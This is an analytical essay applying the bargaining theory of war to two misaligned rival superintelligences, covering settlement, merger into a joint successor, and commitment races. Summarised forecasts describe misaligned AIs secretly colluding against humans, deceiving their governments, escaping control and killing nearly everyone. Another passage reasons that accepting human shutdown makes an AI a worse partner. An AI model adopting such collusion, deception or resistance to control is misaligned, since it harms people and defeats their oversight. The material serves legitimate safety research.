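# War between rival superintelligences in the bargaining theory of war

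## The bargaining theory of war and the case of two superintelligences

The bargaining theory of war, developed in political science and economics, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same territory or power, and each could try to take it by force. Fighting kills people and destroys wealth that the sides could have shared, so the theory tries to explain why they didn't agree on a division beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gave the theory the form that most later writers extend or dispute.

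Theorists developed the bargaining theory of war to explain wars between states. Writers on AI have since applied it to conflicts in which one or both sides are AI systems. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses it to study war between humanity and AI of broadly human ability. The textbook chapter *Conflict*, from the AI Safety Book, uses the standard causes of war to explain why AI agents might fight each other instead of negotiating. Two rival superintelligences are a more extreme case. Both sides are AIs that far exceed the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including strategy and research, and they reach that level within weeks of each other. Whether they fight would matter to people, even though neither AI would be acting on people's behalf.

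### Why war is a puzzle

Fearon starts with the puzzle that wars keep happening even though they are costly. Some could be explained by irrational leaders, or by leaders who gain from war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. He sets both explanations aside and asks why leaders who act for their whole state and weigh the costs and risks still end up fighting.

If a war ends with one side holding two thirds of a disputed province, both sides would have done better to agree to that border at the start. This is true even if the winner thinks the gains were worth the losses, because an agreement would have given it the same land without them. So an explanation of war between rational opponents has to show why they missed a settlement both would have preferred, not just why fighting looked attractive.

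Several familiar explanations fail this test, in Fearon's view. One is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Under anarchy nothing stops a state from attacking, but it could still choose a deal that would leave it better off than attacking. Another is that each side expected to gain more from war than it would lose. This compares war with doing nothing, but the relevant comparison is with the best available settlement. The growth of a rival is also not enough by itself to explain war, since a rising state has good reason to offer concessions to avoid being attacked while it is still weak.

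### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two sides, A and B, divide a stake worth 1. A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. If they fight instead, A wins the whole stake with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units as the stake.

A's expected value from war is then p − a, and B's is 1 − p − b. A does better with a settlement than with war when x is greater than p − a, and B does better when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which rearranges to x less than p + b. Any share for A between p − a and p + b is therefore better for both than war. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width, a + b, equals the two sides' combined cost of fighting.

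If A would win with probability p = 0.7 and war would cost each side 0.1, then war is worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B. These add up to 0.8, and the missing 0.2 is the total cost of the war. Any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both sides better off than fighting. At 0.7, each side gains 0.1 over what it could expect from war, while at 0.79, B gains only 0.01. Both sides therefore want a deal, but they can still disagree over A's share within this range because each wants more for itself.

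Branislav Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, draws out two less obvious results. First, whether peace holds does not depend on the existing border. Suppose A currently has 0.9 in the example above. B has 0.1 and could expect 0.2 from war, so B would rather fight than accept this. But A would rather give up some ground than fight, as long as it keeps more than 0.6, so the border moves into the range and there is no war. Second, a side that is sure to lose keeps some bargaining power as long as it can impose costs on the winner. If A is certain to win, war is still worth only 0.9 to A after costs, so A does better by leaving B something less than 0.1 than by conquering it.

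The costs in the model, a and b, are relative to the value of the prize. Fearon notes that if two states have little to gain from beating each other, a and b are large even when the war would do little damage. As the prize grows, the same destruction makes for smaller costs, and the bargaining range narrows.

### What the result depends on

The model treats each side as rational and unitary, meaning a single decision-maker with one set of goals. In their survey *The Reasons for Wars*, the economists Jackson and Morelli (2009) loosely define a rational agent as one that picks the action with the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs. The beliefs may be wrong, and the payoffs need not be good for anyone else.

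The result also depends on each side's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral side is indifferent between half the stake for sure and a coin flip for all of it, while a risk-averse side prefers the half. The result holds for both kinds of side. Risk aversion widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, so two risk-averse sides would have such deals available even if war cost nothing. If a side prefers the coin flip, there may be no division that both sides prefer to war. Fearon compares a leader with this preference to a compulsive gambler and thinks few have existed, though Hitler may have been one.

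He also assumes that the sides can divide the stake as finely as they like, and that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Slantchev points out further simplifications: the winner takes everything, there are no draws, and keeping the peace takes no resources.

### Three reasons why a deal can fail

If a bargaining range exists and the sides still fight, something must have kept them from finding a settlement within it or from sticking to one. Fearon offers three possible explanations and finds two of them much more convincing than the third.

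Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. Fearon argues that ignorance alone explains little, because the two sides could tell each other what they know and both would gain. But each has an incentive to lie. A weak side gains by looking strong, and a strong side may hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise, so neither has much reason to believe what the other says. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimated chances of winning added up to far more than 1, and Russia made no real compromises over Korea or Manchuria, although most historians think Japan would have met it halfway. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved,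 but the Russians had no reason to believe mere announcements, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later have reason to break it. This can happen even when the opponents know everything about each other. In 1939 Stalin wanted Finland to cede tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns believed he would use the stronger position to press for more, and he had no way to bind himself not to. They refused, and the Winter War followed, though Fearon thinks both governments wanted to avoid it. The islands were part of what was in dispute and also a source of military strength, so ceding them would have weakened Finland in every later negotiation.

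Strength can also shift without any concession. A side whose chance of winning a war is growing cannot credibly promise to forgo what it will soon be able to demand. If the shift is large enough, the declining side may do best to launch a preventive strike, attacking now because its rival will be relatively stronger later. A side launches a preemptive strike, by contrast, because it believes its rival is about to attack.

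Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to show why a first-strike advantage is dangerous. Each prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose, in the earlier example, that A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.6 if B does. A will now keep the peace only if its share is at least 0.8 − 0.1, and B only if A's share is at most 0.6 + 0.1. Both limits are 0.7, so that is the only division both sides will accept, and any larger first-strike advantage would leave none. Fearon doubts that this logic has started many wars by itself. He thinks it more often aggravates other causes by leaving less room for a deal.

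An indivisible stake is a prize that the sides cannot split in a way both would accept. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing of his explanations because states can pay each other, bring other issues into the deal, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, he notes, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Domestic politics usually rules out such solutions, and alternating kings in Spain would have violated too many conventions to be workable. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that the costs of fighting guarantee that there are agreements both sides prefer to war, even when the prize is indivisible. Powell treats indivisibility as a commitment problem because neither side can commit to honouring those agreements.

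Jackson and Morelli also attribute wars to leaders whose incentives differ from those of their people, and to negotiations among many parties in which every possible agreement can be blocked by some coalition. Slantchev and Powell both point out that war can be the better choice when holding off a rival year after year costs more than a war that would remove it. How long a war lasts also depends on its cause. Jackson and Morelli expect a war over hidden strength to end fairly soon if the sides can make binding agreements, since fighting shows who is strong. A war over promises that nobody can enforce may last until one side wins or the costs become unbearable.

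### Two superintelligences, weeks apart

In the scenario, one AI, the leader, becomes superintelligent, and a rival, the follower, does the same days or weeks later. Both are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals that their makers did not intend and would not endorse. The two AIs' goals also differ. No higher authority can enforce a bargain between them. The prize is control of the Earth and then of space, up to the reachable universe, meaning all the galaxies that settlers from Earth could still reach.

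A gap of a few weeks would hardly matter between states, but it could matter here because of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, the research yields better systems, and those speed it up again. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss how this could quickly give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals. Two of their worries about competition between the United States and China match Fearon's causes of war. AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, so two sides might go to war each believing that it had a good chance of winning. Each side might also fear that the other was about to overtake it. They also warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself become dominant. If the rivals were two escaped AIs instead of two states, the fear of being overtaken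 seems to apply about as much. Capabilities may be less of a problem to assess, since a superintelligence could be much better than a human government at judging what another AI can do.

The absence of a higher authority is the assumption that fits best, though humans could be a third party to the negotiation. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft on whether advanced AI would leave one dominant power or several, raises the possibility that humanity keeps some influence as a member of a coalition even when most of the superintelligences are misaligned. This is plausible in the early weeks, because people would still be running much of what the AIs depended on. With three parties, Jackson and Morelli's blocking coalitions would become relevant.

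The assumption of rationality also fits superintelligences, probably better than it fits governments. Fearon knew he was describing an ideal case. He suspected that states may disagree about their relative strength more because of the limits of human reasoning than because of military secrets. He knew of no clear case in the diplomatic record of leaders lowering their estimate of their own odds of victory because an opponent refused to back down. Two superintelligences should not make that mistake. That would remove one important source of human wars, but not the causes that Fearon derived for perfectly rational opponents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the general point that such failures stem from strategic incentives and not from a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not avoid them by default.

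An agent that is rational in Jackson and Morelli's sense can also have any goal. They describe leaders whom no agreement can satisfy because their aim is incompatible with another population's well-being or autonomy. A misaligned AI could have a goal like that with respect to its rival, but nothing in the scenario implies that it would. If its goal only requires a lot of resources, the two AIs still have plenty to trade.

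It is less clear that each AI would be a single actor. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay on the effects of running many general AIs at once, argues that developers will have strong incentives to copy a capable system many times and let the copies share what they learn. Each side would then be a large population. The model's single decision-maker describes copies with the same goals better than it describes any state, with its ministries and voters. But if the copies' goals drift apart, something like the conflict between leaders and their people returns.

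The basic model's fixed probability of victory, p, fits this case worst. Between these two AIs, p could change from day to day, and it is not obvious in whose favour. The leader might use its head start to pull further ahead, or the follower might catch up. Rendall and colleagues report doubts about how fast this could happen, some of them from Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Part of the prize would also be a source of strength, as with the Finnish islands. An AI that conceded data centres and chip factories would give its rival the means to win the next dispute.

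The remaining assumptions depend on facts that the scenario does not specify. Whether the two AIs would be averse to risk, and whether they could divide the prize, depends on their goals. Both would surely lose something by fighting, but it is uncertain how large those losses would be relative to a prize of this size. They might also lose something in peace, if each had to keep guarding against the other.

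Opinion on the outcome falls into three camps. One expects the AIs to settle or even to merge, replacing themselves with a single successor that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals. In *trade or merge?*, a 2008 mailing list post, Wei Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AIs than to companies. The second camp holds that rational superintelligences could still fight, for the reasons Fearon gave. The third doubts that there would be a real contest, because it expects the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat all opposition and keep control, before the follower can do much about it. The camps disagree about whether a fast-growing rival invites a preventive strike, whether two AIs could inspect each other well enough to make lies and broken promises impractical, whether two parties can share control of the future, and whether so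 large a prize makes a deal easier or harder. *The Polarity Problem* warns that humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs in a world where many of the AIs are aligned.

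## The view that rival superintelligences would settle or merge

The first camp expects two superintelligences to reach one of the settlements that both would prefer to war. Its members think it presumptuous to predict that such agents would knowingly end up with a result that each ranks below one they could have agreed on. The AIs might also find ways to agree that no human has thought of.

But the states in Fearon's model would also gain from settling, and greater intelligence doesn't by itself make a promise binding. The more persuasive versions of the view therefore include a way for two AIs to bind themselves to a deal, usually by merging.

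Two AIs that want to fill the universe with different things would still have a reason to bargain if a war could destroy them both. Some critics doubt this because the AIs seem to be in pure conflict, where every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Any alliance would then last only until one AI became strong enough to turn on its partner. But pure conflict requires the two payoffs to add up to the same total in every outcome. Suppose winning the universe is worth 1 to either AI and losing it is worth 0. The payoffs add up to 1 if one AI wins, but to 0 if the two destroy each other. Two equally matched AIs would therefore both prefer a coin toss for everything to a war that might leave neither with anything. The worry about later betrayal is harder to answer, and the main answer is merger.

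### Why an ordinary treaty may not hold

Suppose countries A and B both know that A would win a war with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, give A the victory on nine of the ten faces, and save the money. But if B wins the roll, A can still attack, again with a 0.9 chance of winning. The die raises B's chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99, so B has no reason to accept it. B could instead surrender in return for a payment that reflects its one-in-ten chance of winning, but once A ruled B, it could take the payment back.

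Defenders of the first view think people usually fail to cooperate more because they can't enforce agreements than because they disagree over shares. Large companies, for example, lose a lot to shirking, office politics and the cost of monitoring staff. Everyone might gain from an agreement to stop, but no one can make it binding, which is a very simple form of the commitment problem. If AIs could make binding promises, they would remove a large part of this problem.

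### How a merger would work

Dai's 2008 comparison with companies explains why a merger might do this. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trading requires them to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of this but adds agency costs, the losses when managers and employees pursue their own interests instead of the company's. Dai argued that AIs could avoid agency costs too, by creating a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and handing it all their information and assets. The new AI would have no separate interests. The original AIs would need to check it only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with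 no rivals. Writers on AI also call such a merger a value handshake.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The AIs negotiate a design for the successor, including how much weight each goal gets. They don't need to trust each other for this, only to communicate.
2. They build the successor in a place that both can watch.
3. They transfer their resources to it gradually.
4. The original AIs shut down, and the successor pursues the agreed mixture.

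Much depends on the third step. The islands Finland considered ceding would have strengthened the country it feared. In a merger, whatever an AI gives up goes to the successor, which is bound by the deal, so neither rival gains an advantage over the other.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast of the coming years, uses this logic to explain how two hostile superintelligences could replace themselves with a common successor without trusting each other. Suppose each side has 100 units of infrastructure and has handed 30 of them to the successor. A side that now breaks the deal has 70 units left against 130, made up of the 30 it gave away and the other side's 100. Both sides may well hide some data centres, but once the successor runs most of the infrastructure on each side, it can hunt for the hidden ones.

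The early stages are riskier when the sides are unequal. If the leader has 70 units and the follower 30, the leader can outmatch everything else combined until it has handed over about 29% of its infrastructure. The follower could ask the leader to go first. The leader would lose little by doing so, because the units it gave up would still protect its share of the deal. The calculation assumes that strength adds up, and a successful surprise attack could make the calculation wrong.

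Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. They could all adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party checking that they did. He noted that this process might stop once only two groups remained, because there would be no third party left. Two rival superintelligences would be in that position from the start, so they would probably have to build a new AI under joint observation.

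Either way, at least one of the AIs must be able to build a mind that reliably has the intended goals. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this impossible today but expect it to be easy once someone has solved alignment for superintelligences. In the scenario, the AIs are misaligned because their human makers had not solved alignment. Two AIs that became superintelligent only weeks ago may not have solved it either. If they haven't, they could end up with a successor that neither wants.

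### Combining two goals

In the simplest version, the successor maximises a weighted sum of the two AIs' goals. It picks the outcome with the highest value of w × u + (1 − w) × v, where u is how well the outcome satisfies A's goal and v is how well it satisfies B's, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on A's goal.

In the earlier example, war is worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B. If each AI's goal also has diminishing returns, so that a share x of the universe is worth the square root of x, then a quarter of the universe is worth half as much as all of it. With w = 0.6, the successor gives A about 69% of the universe and B about 31%. These shares are worth about 0.83 to A and 0.55 to B, which is more than either could expect from fighting.

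Any other w between about 0.43 and 0.83 would also leave both AIs better off than war. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.7 to 0.9, war is worth 0.8 to A and nothing to B, and the range rises to between 0.57 and 1. The weights therefore reflect the AIs' relative strength, including their ability to do damage. If B could destroy half of what A values, A would have good reason to accept a lower w.

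A weighted sum does not always divide resources this way. If each AI valued every additional galaxy as much as the last, a successor with w = 0.6 would give A the whole universe, and B would do better to fight. If one goal turns out to be much easier to satisfy, the successor gets more from pursuing it and may ignore the other completely, and the AIs may not be able to predict which goal will be easier when they set the weights. They could avoid this by fixing the shares directly, or by letting a lottery decide which goal the successor pursues. A lottery that chose A's goal with probability 0.7 would be worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, which is better than war for both.

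The two AIs may also disagree about facts. Dai proposed averaging their beliefs along with their goals. They could also bet, by designing the successor to give more weight to the goals of whichever AI's predictions prove more accurate. Each AI would accept such a bet because it expects to win. If they disagreed about the quality of each other's weapons, for example, they could make the weights depend on the result of a weapons test.

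### Settlements in two fictional forecasts

*AI 2027* has two endings, and in both a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1 ends the rivalry between an American and a Chinese AI. In the first ending, both AIs are misaligned, with somewhat different goals, and they secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each then tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries give their AIs more and more factories and arms. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which Consensus-1 will replace them both. People believe it will serve everyone, but it pursues a compromise between the goals of its two predecessors.

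In the second ending, the United States slows down and builds an AI that does what its makers intended, while the Chinese AI remains misaligned. The Chinese AI secretly offers its rival a deal. The American side is stronger, so its AI gets most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI gets the rest. Here Consensus-1 mainly enforces a treaty between AIs whose goals remain separate. Over several months, both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1.

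These endings illustrate how a settlement might work, but they are not evidence that one would happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the forecast by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they describe much of it as guesswork. They compare predicting such AIs' strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The AIs in the forecast have months to carry out the deal, with governments and inspectors helping to replace the chips. Two AIs whose relative strength could change from day to day might not have that long.

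A newer forecast from the same group, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), makes the settlement look less secure. Two misaligned AIs face a third that is loyal to the United States. The misaligned pair give themselves only a 10% chance of taking over the world, but they end up with 75% of space because they can threaten great destruction and the loyal AI is averse both to loss of life and to the risk of losing everything. The AIs need almost a year to make enough chips for Consensus-1, during which governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and the deal could collapse at any time. Even at the end, the AIs are not entirely confident that Consensus-1 has the goals they designed for it. Daniel Kokotajlo commented that the events felt a bit too fast and too optimistic, and might instead have led to a third world war. He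 still took the scenario seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

### Objections to merger

Today's AI systems are neural networks with no explicit goal function to combine. Whatever goals they have are spread across huge numbers of parameters that nobody can yet fully interpret. One reply is that the AIs would not need to write their goals down. They could find the part of each network that evaluates outcomes and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of the two evaluations. They would still need to put the evaluations on a common scale. If one network's scores ran from 0 to 1 and the other's from 0 to 1,000, the second network's scores would dominate an equally weighted average.

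Another reply is that some AIs will have goals that are easy to separate from the rest of the network, and that these AIs will merge and outcompete the others. This may be true in the long run, but selection needs a large population of AIs and time to work, and the scenario has only two AIs and a few weeks. The treaty-enforcing version of Consensus-1 avoids the difficulty more directly, because an agreement about who controls which galaxies can refer to the galaxies without mentioning the AIs' goals. But both AIs would then survive as separate agents, so this would be a settlement and not a full merger.

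A second doubt is about timing. Current AIs cannot merge, and their ability to coordinate will probably improve step by step. When AIs first take over important decisions, they may be only slightly better than people at coordinating. If so, they would have good reason to rely on law, compromise and trade, as people do, and the world might have time to notice if AIs began to act as one. Defenders of merger reply that gradual improvement doesn't stop sufficiently advanced AIs from acting as a single agent. This seems right for two superintelligences, but the objection is mostly about the period before superintelligence. An intelligence explosion could make that period short. However, an AI could become superhuman at research some time before it became good at making deals with an unfamiliar kind of mind. Humans evolved to understand other humans, whereas two AIs may have little in common.

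An AI might also find it easier than a person to break a deal, because it could hide copies of itself in many places, while a person who cheats has one body and struggles to hide from the police. Hidden copies are therefore a serious problem for any merger. Whether the AIs could inspect each other well enough to find them is a separate question.

Merger also does not settle how much each AI gets. In the earlier example, A prefers a weight of 0.83 on A's goal, while B prefers a weight of 0.43 on it. Both AIs would do better under either weight than in a war, so the wastefulness of war does not help them choose. Defenders suggest that the AIs could use a formal bargaining rule, which calculates a division from each side's goals and alternatives to a deal. But different rules give different divisions, and each AI would have reason to favour the rule that suited it. If both had already made binding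 demands, those demands might be incompatible.

If the weights reflect strength, the AIs may also want to build weapons before they negotiate. The usual reply is that they could predict how an arms race would go and set the weights accordingly, without running it. That works only if their predictions roughly agree, and an AI might gain by exaggerating its strength or by dragging out the talks while it catches up. Merger is therefore a better answer to the commitment problem than to the problems of private information and choosing a division.

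### Why peace between the AIs need not help people

Some people hope to control powerful AIs by playing them off against each other. AIs that are misaligned with people are probably misaligned with each other too, so people might be able to reward one for exposing another. The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives several reasons to reject this plan.

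The first argument is that good reasoners may come to reason in similar ways, so that each AI could predict the other by examining its own thinking. They might then cooperate without communicating. People would be left out, because the AIs could not predict them as well and they could not predict the AIs. This is the most speculative of the arguments, and the essay treats it as plausible but unnecessary.

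A more practical reason is that the AIs could agree to create a successor that pursues both their goals, while people could not join the agreement. People who don't know how to specify human values or check whether an AI has them cannot tell whether the successor would honour their share. Either AI could teach them how, but then the AIs would have to share the universe with another party. If people could verify an AI's intentions, they would hardly need two rivals, since they could make a deal with one.

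The essay's most general reason is that the powerful can negotiate with each other faster than with anyone else. In its example, a tribe tries to play two colonising nations against each other. The nations hate each other, but their diplomats meet often and understand each other quickly. By the time one nation has considered the tribe's offer, the tribe's plan has become a minor item in a much larger negotiation, and the two nations reach a better bargain that leaves the tribe worse off.

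Commenters on the essay object that colonial powers fought each other constantly and that local peoples often chose sides, with some doing much better than others as a result. One commenter gives the example of the Cherokee, who fared better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. This is a fair objection to the idea that rivals reliably cooperate. But European powers divided up most of Africa while remaining enemies, so people might lose out whether or not the AIs made peace.

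Another objection is that some AIs might be partly aligned and form a coalition with people, as the democracies did in the Second World War. The scenario rules this out because both AIs are misaligned. In the early weeks, one AI might still offer people a good deal in return for help against the other. People would then face country B's problem with the die, since they could not enforce the deal once their help stopped mattering.

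Dai returned to the subject in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, which answers a more hopeful view held by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson compared a world of far more capable robots to a country people choose to retire in. The retirees would have few useful skills to offer, so they would mainly need the robots to respect their property rights. If the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people's property, people could live comfortably on their savings. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves, so people might lose that protection.

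Dai also pointed out that human control could make an AI a worse partner. An AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals could not easily merge with one that doesn't, because people could then alter the merged AI. Two misaligned AIs that had escaped human control would not have this difficulty.

The endings of *AI 2027* show that a settlement between AIs need not benefit anyone else. In the first, Consensus-1 has no rival left to worry about, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone because people are in the way of its expansion. In the second, people flourish under American leadership because one of the two AIs represents their interests. The Chinese government's AI also negotiates, but it agrees to let the United States overthrow that government in return for a few percent more of space.

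## The view that rational superintelligences could still fight

The second camp agrees that two superintelligences would probably have settlements available that both preferred to war, but doubts that they would always reach one. Its members don't predict a war, but they argue that some causes of war could affect even perfectly rational agents, and that two new AIs might not have time to remove the other causes.

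Clifton sets out this view systematically in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities or better. The essay is part of a 2022 series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, on whether research done in advance could prevent such conflicts.

### Six causes of costly conflict

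Clifton calls a conflict costly if there was another outcome that every agent involved would have preferred. Two AIs that wasted half their resources guarding against each other would count, even if they never went to war, and Clifton concedes that the definition doesn't single out the catastrophic cases. The agents are rational in Jackson and Morelli's sense.

Under these definitions, Clifton finds six ways a costly conflict can arise. In four of them, each AI correctly predicts the other's strategy and neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. In the other two, at least one AI is wrong about what the other will do.

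| Cause | How it leads to conflict | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | One AI gambles that the other is weak or unwilling to fight, and the other can't or won't show that it isn't | Yes |
| Inability to commit | Both want a deal, but neither can bind itself to keep it | Yes |
| Indivisible stake, no lottery | The AIs can't split the prize and can't draw lots for it | Yes |
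| A bad equilibrium | Each expects hostility and is right to, although peace would also have been stable | Yes |
| Miscoordination | Each aims at a peaceful outcome, but the two aim at different ones | No |
| Fear of cooperation-punishers | One AI refuses every deal because it suspects that the other attacks those who offer to cooperate | No |

The first three rows list Fearon's explanations. He assumed that opponents would find an efficient equilibrium (one where no other outcome is better for both sides) whenever one existed. Clifton assumes only that each agent maximises its own expected value, which also allows the last three explanations. Of these, Clifton takes miscoordination seriously and thinks the other two are unlikely.

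### How complete the list is

Clifton argues informally that these causes cover all but a few implausible cases. The argument starts with AIs that know everything about each other's strength and goals, and relies on a 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues. Suppose the AIs can make conditional commitments, such as "I will keep the peace if you have bound yourself to do the same", and can hold a lottery whose result both observe. Then any achievable outcome that gives each AI more than it could guarantee itself alone is an equilibrium. So if every equilibrium involves conflict, the AIs must lack either the commitments or the lottery.

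If the AIs don't know everything about each other, private information can also prevent an efficient equilibrium, but only if they can't or won't reveal it. This completes the list of reasons an efficient equilibrium might not exist. If one does exist and the AIs still fight, they are either in a worse equilibrium or not in equilibrium at all. If they are not in equilibrium, either each was trying to reach an efficient outcome and they failed to coordinate, or at least one was playing a strategy that could never have led to an efficient outcome. If the AIs can make conditional commitments, the only reason Clifton can find for playing such a strategy is the fear of being punished for cooperating.

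Most of this argument holds. An efficient equilibrium either exists or it doesn't, and the AIs are either in it or not, so every case fits one of the rows. But the list is complete partly because its categories are broad. Miscoordination covers nearly every case in which two AIs hope for peace but misjudge each other's strategy, whatever caused the misjudgement. Clifton also asserts without proof that fear of punishment is the only reason to choose a strategy that rules out peace.

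The treatment of indivisible stakes is also slightly inconsistent. The list includes them as a cause of costly conflict when no lottery is possible, but according to a footnote, a rational war over an indivisible stake isn't costly, since neither side could be compensated for giving it up. Whether such a war is costly seems to depend on whether a lottery the AIs can't hold still counts as an outcome they missed.

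### Why capability may come too late

Superintelligences could be much better than states at making binding promises and proving what they know. Clifton accepts this, and mentions merging with a rival and letting it inspect copies of oneself. But these methods might fail for three reasons.

Early AIs may be opaque to each other. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives the opacity of AI systems as one reason people and AIs might misjudge each other, and two AIs could have the same trouble. They might be able to design more transparent successors, but this would take time and computing power away from research or weapons. An AI that stops to make itself readable while its rival does not could fall fatally behind. Both would be better off if both stopped, but they would have to agree to that while they were still opaque. This worry is more serious if the rivals are only a few weeks apart.

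AIs might also gain the power to destroy before they can build a trustworthy successor. Clifton considers a slow transition in which AIs that are not yet superintelligent can start wars but can't examine an opponent's workings or foresee conflicts well. This applies less clearly to two superintelligences, but even superintelligences that had not yet solved alignment could use weapons that people had already built.

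Finally, some facts may be too complicated to prove. How willing an AI is to fight might depend on so many details that a rival could find out only by simulating it with a lot of computing power, and the rival might still doubt that the details it simulated were the real ones. Clifton's example is a pair of vast civilisations in the far future. AIs that are a few weeks old might be simpler, though they would also have less computing power for simulations.

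Clifton adds that a partial improvement could make matters worse, because AIs that become better at making credible threats before they become good at making credible promises may threaten more often and carry out more threats. The evidence for this is thin, since Clifton cites internal modelling that readers can't check.

### Incompatible commitments

Even perfect honesty and perfectly binding promises would not rule out miscoordination. Suppose two AIs are equally likely to win a war, and fighting would cause each of them losses worth 20% of the stake. War is worth 30% of the stake to each, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30%. Both AIs know all of this. Each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to commit to a demand for 60% or stay flexible. A flexible AI accepts 40% from a committed rival and splits the stake equally with a flexible one.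 If both commit, their demands exceed the whole stake and they fight.

| | B commits to 60% | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits to 60%** | War: 0.3 each | A 0.6, B 0.4 |
| **A stays flexible** | A 0.4, B 0.6 | 0.5 each |

If A thinks there is a 30% chance that B will commit, then committing is worth 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51 to A, and staying flexible is worth 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.47, so A commits. If B reasons the same way, it commits too. The two demands then add up to 120% of the stake, both AIs are bound to fight for them, and each ends up with 0.3 instead of the 0.5 it would have had if both had stayed flexible.

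Each AI does best to commit whenever it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to do so. Making war more destructive lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. Even if war would leave both AIs with nothing, each would still commit when it thought its rival was less than 20% likely to commit.

Two superintelligences could still go to war even if they predicted each other more accurately than in a case where each gives the other a 30% chance of committing and both then commit. If each AI independently commits half the time and both know it, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour, and they still go to war in one case out of four.

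A better reply is that two AIs that reason alike should expect to make the same choice, so they would get either 0.5 each or 0.3 each. Both would then stay flexible, because that gives them 0.5. Clifton acknowledges that some theories of rational choice avoid conflict in this way when the opponent is similar enough. Two AIs with different makers, goals and strengths might not be.

### Commitment races

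Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains why an AI that waits to learn more before committing itself might do worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Likewise, an AI that learns that its rival has irrevocably demanded 60% of what is in dispute can do no better than accept 40%. Each AI therefore wants to bind itself before it learns what the other has done.

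The race to commit depends on whether an AI commits before it learns of its rival's commitment, not on which AI commits first. Two AIs can both commit before learning of the other's commitment, like two drivers in a game of chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. An AI might even choose not to study its rival until it has committed, so that nothing it learns can weaken its position.

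In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each decide to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are well-known rules for a fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained from a deal.

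Suppose, for example, that war would leave both AIs with nothing. A values every galaxy equally, while B values a share of the universe at the square root of that share. The Nash rule then gives A about 66.7% of the universe, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A about 61.8%. If A insists on the first and B on the second, their demands add up to only about 5% more than the whole universe. Two AIs committed to punishing unfairness could go to war over that 5%, each believing that the other was demanding too much.

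Kokotajlo considers the objection that no superintelligence would be so foolish. He replies that the pressure to commit early could lead AIs to commit before they had thought enough, and that AIs wiser than people can still make mistakes people haven't foreseen. Another objection is that ruinous threats are rare among people. He answers that an AI can bind itself by changing its own code, that some AIs may be hard to retaliate against, and that an AI with few rivals has less reason to worry about its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one, because an AI that rushed into a commitment on the grounds that time might soon run out might also fall for many similar arguments, which would make it less dangerous. He hopes this is true but doesn't count on it.

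The follower's late arrival could help prevent war. If the leader visibly committed to a demand before the follower could commit to anything, the follower would have a strong reason to give way. War could still follow if the follower already had a policy of resisting such demands, perhaps from its training or an earlier stage of its development.

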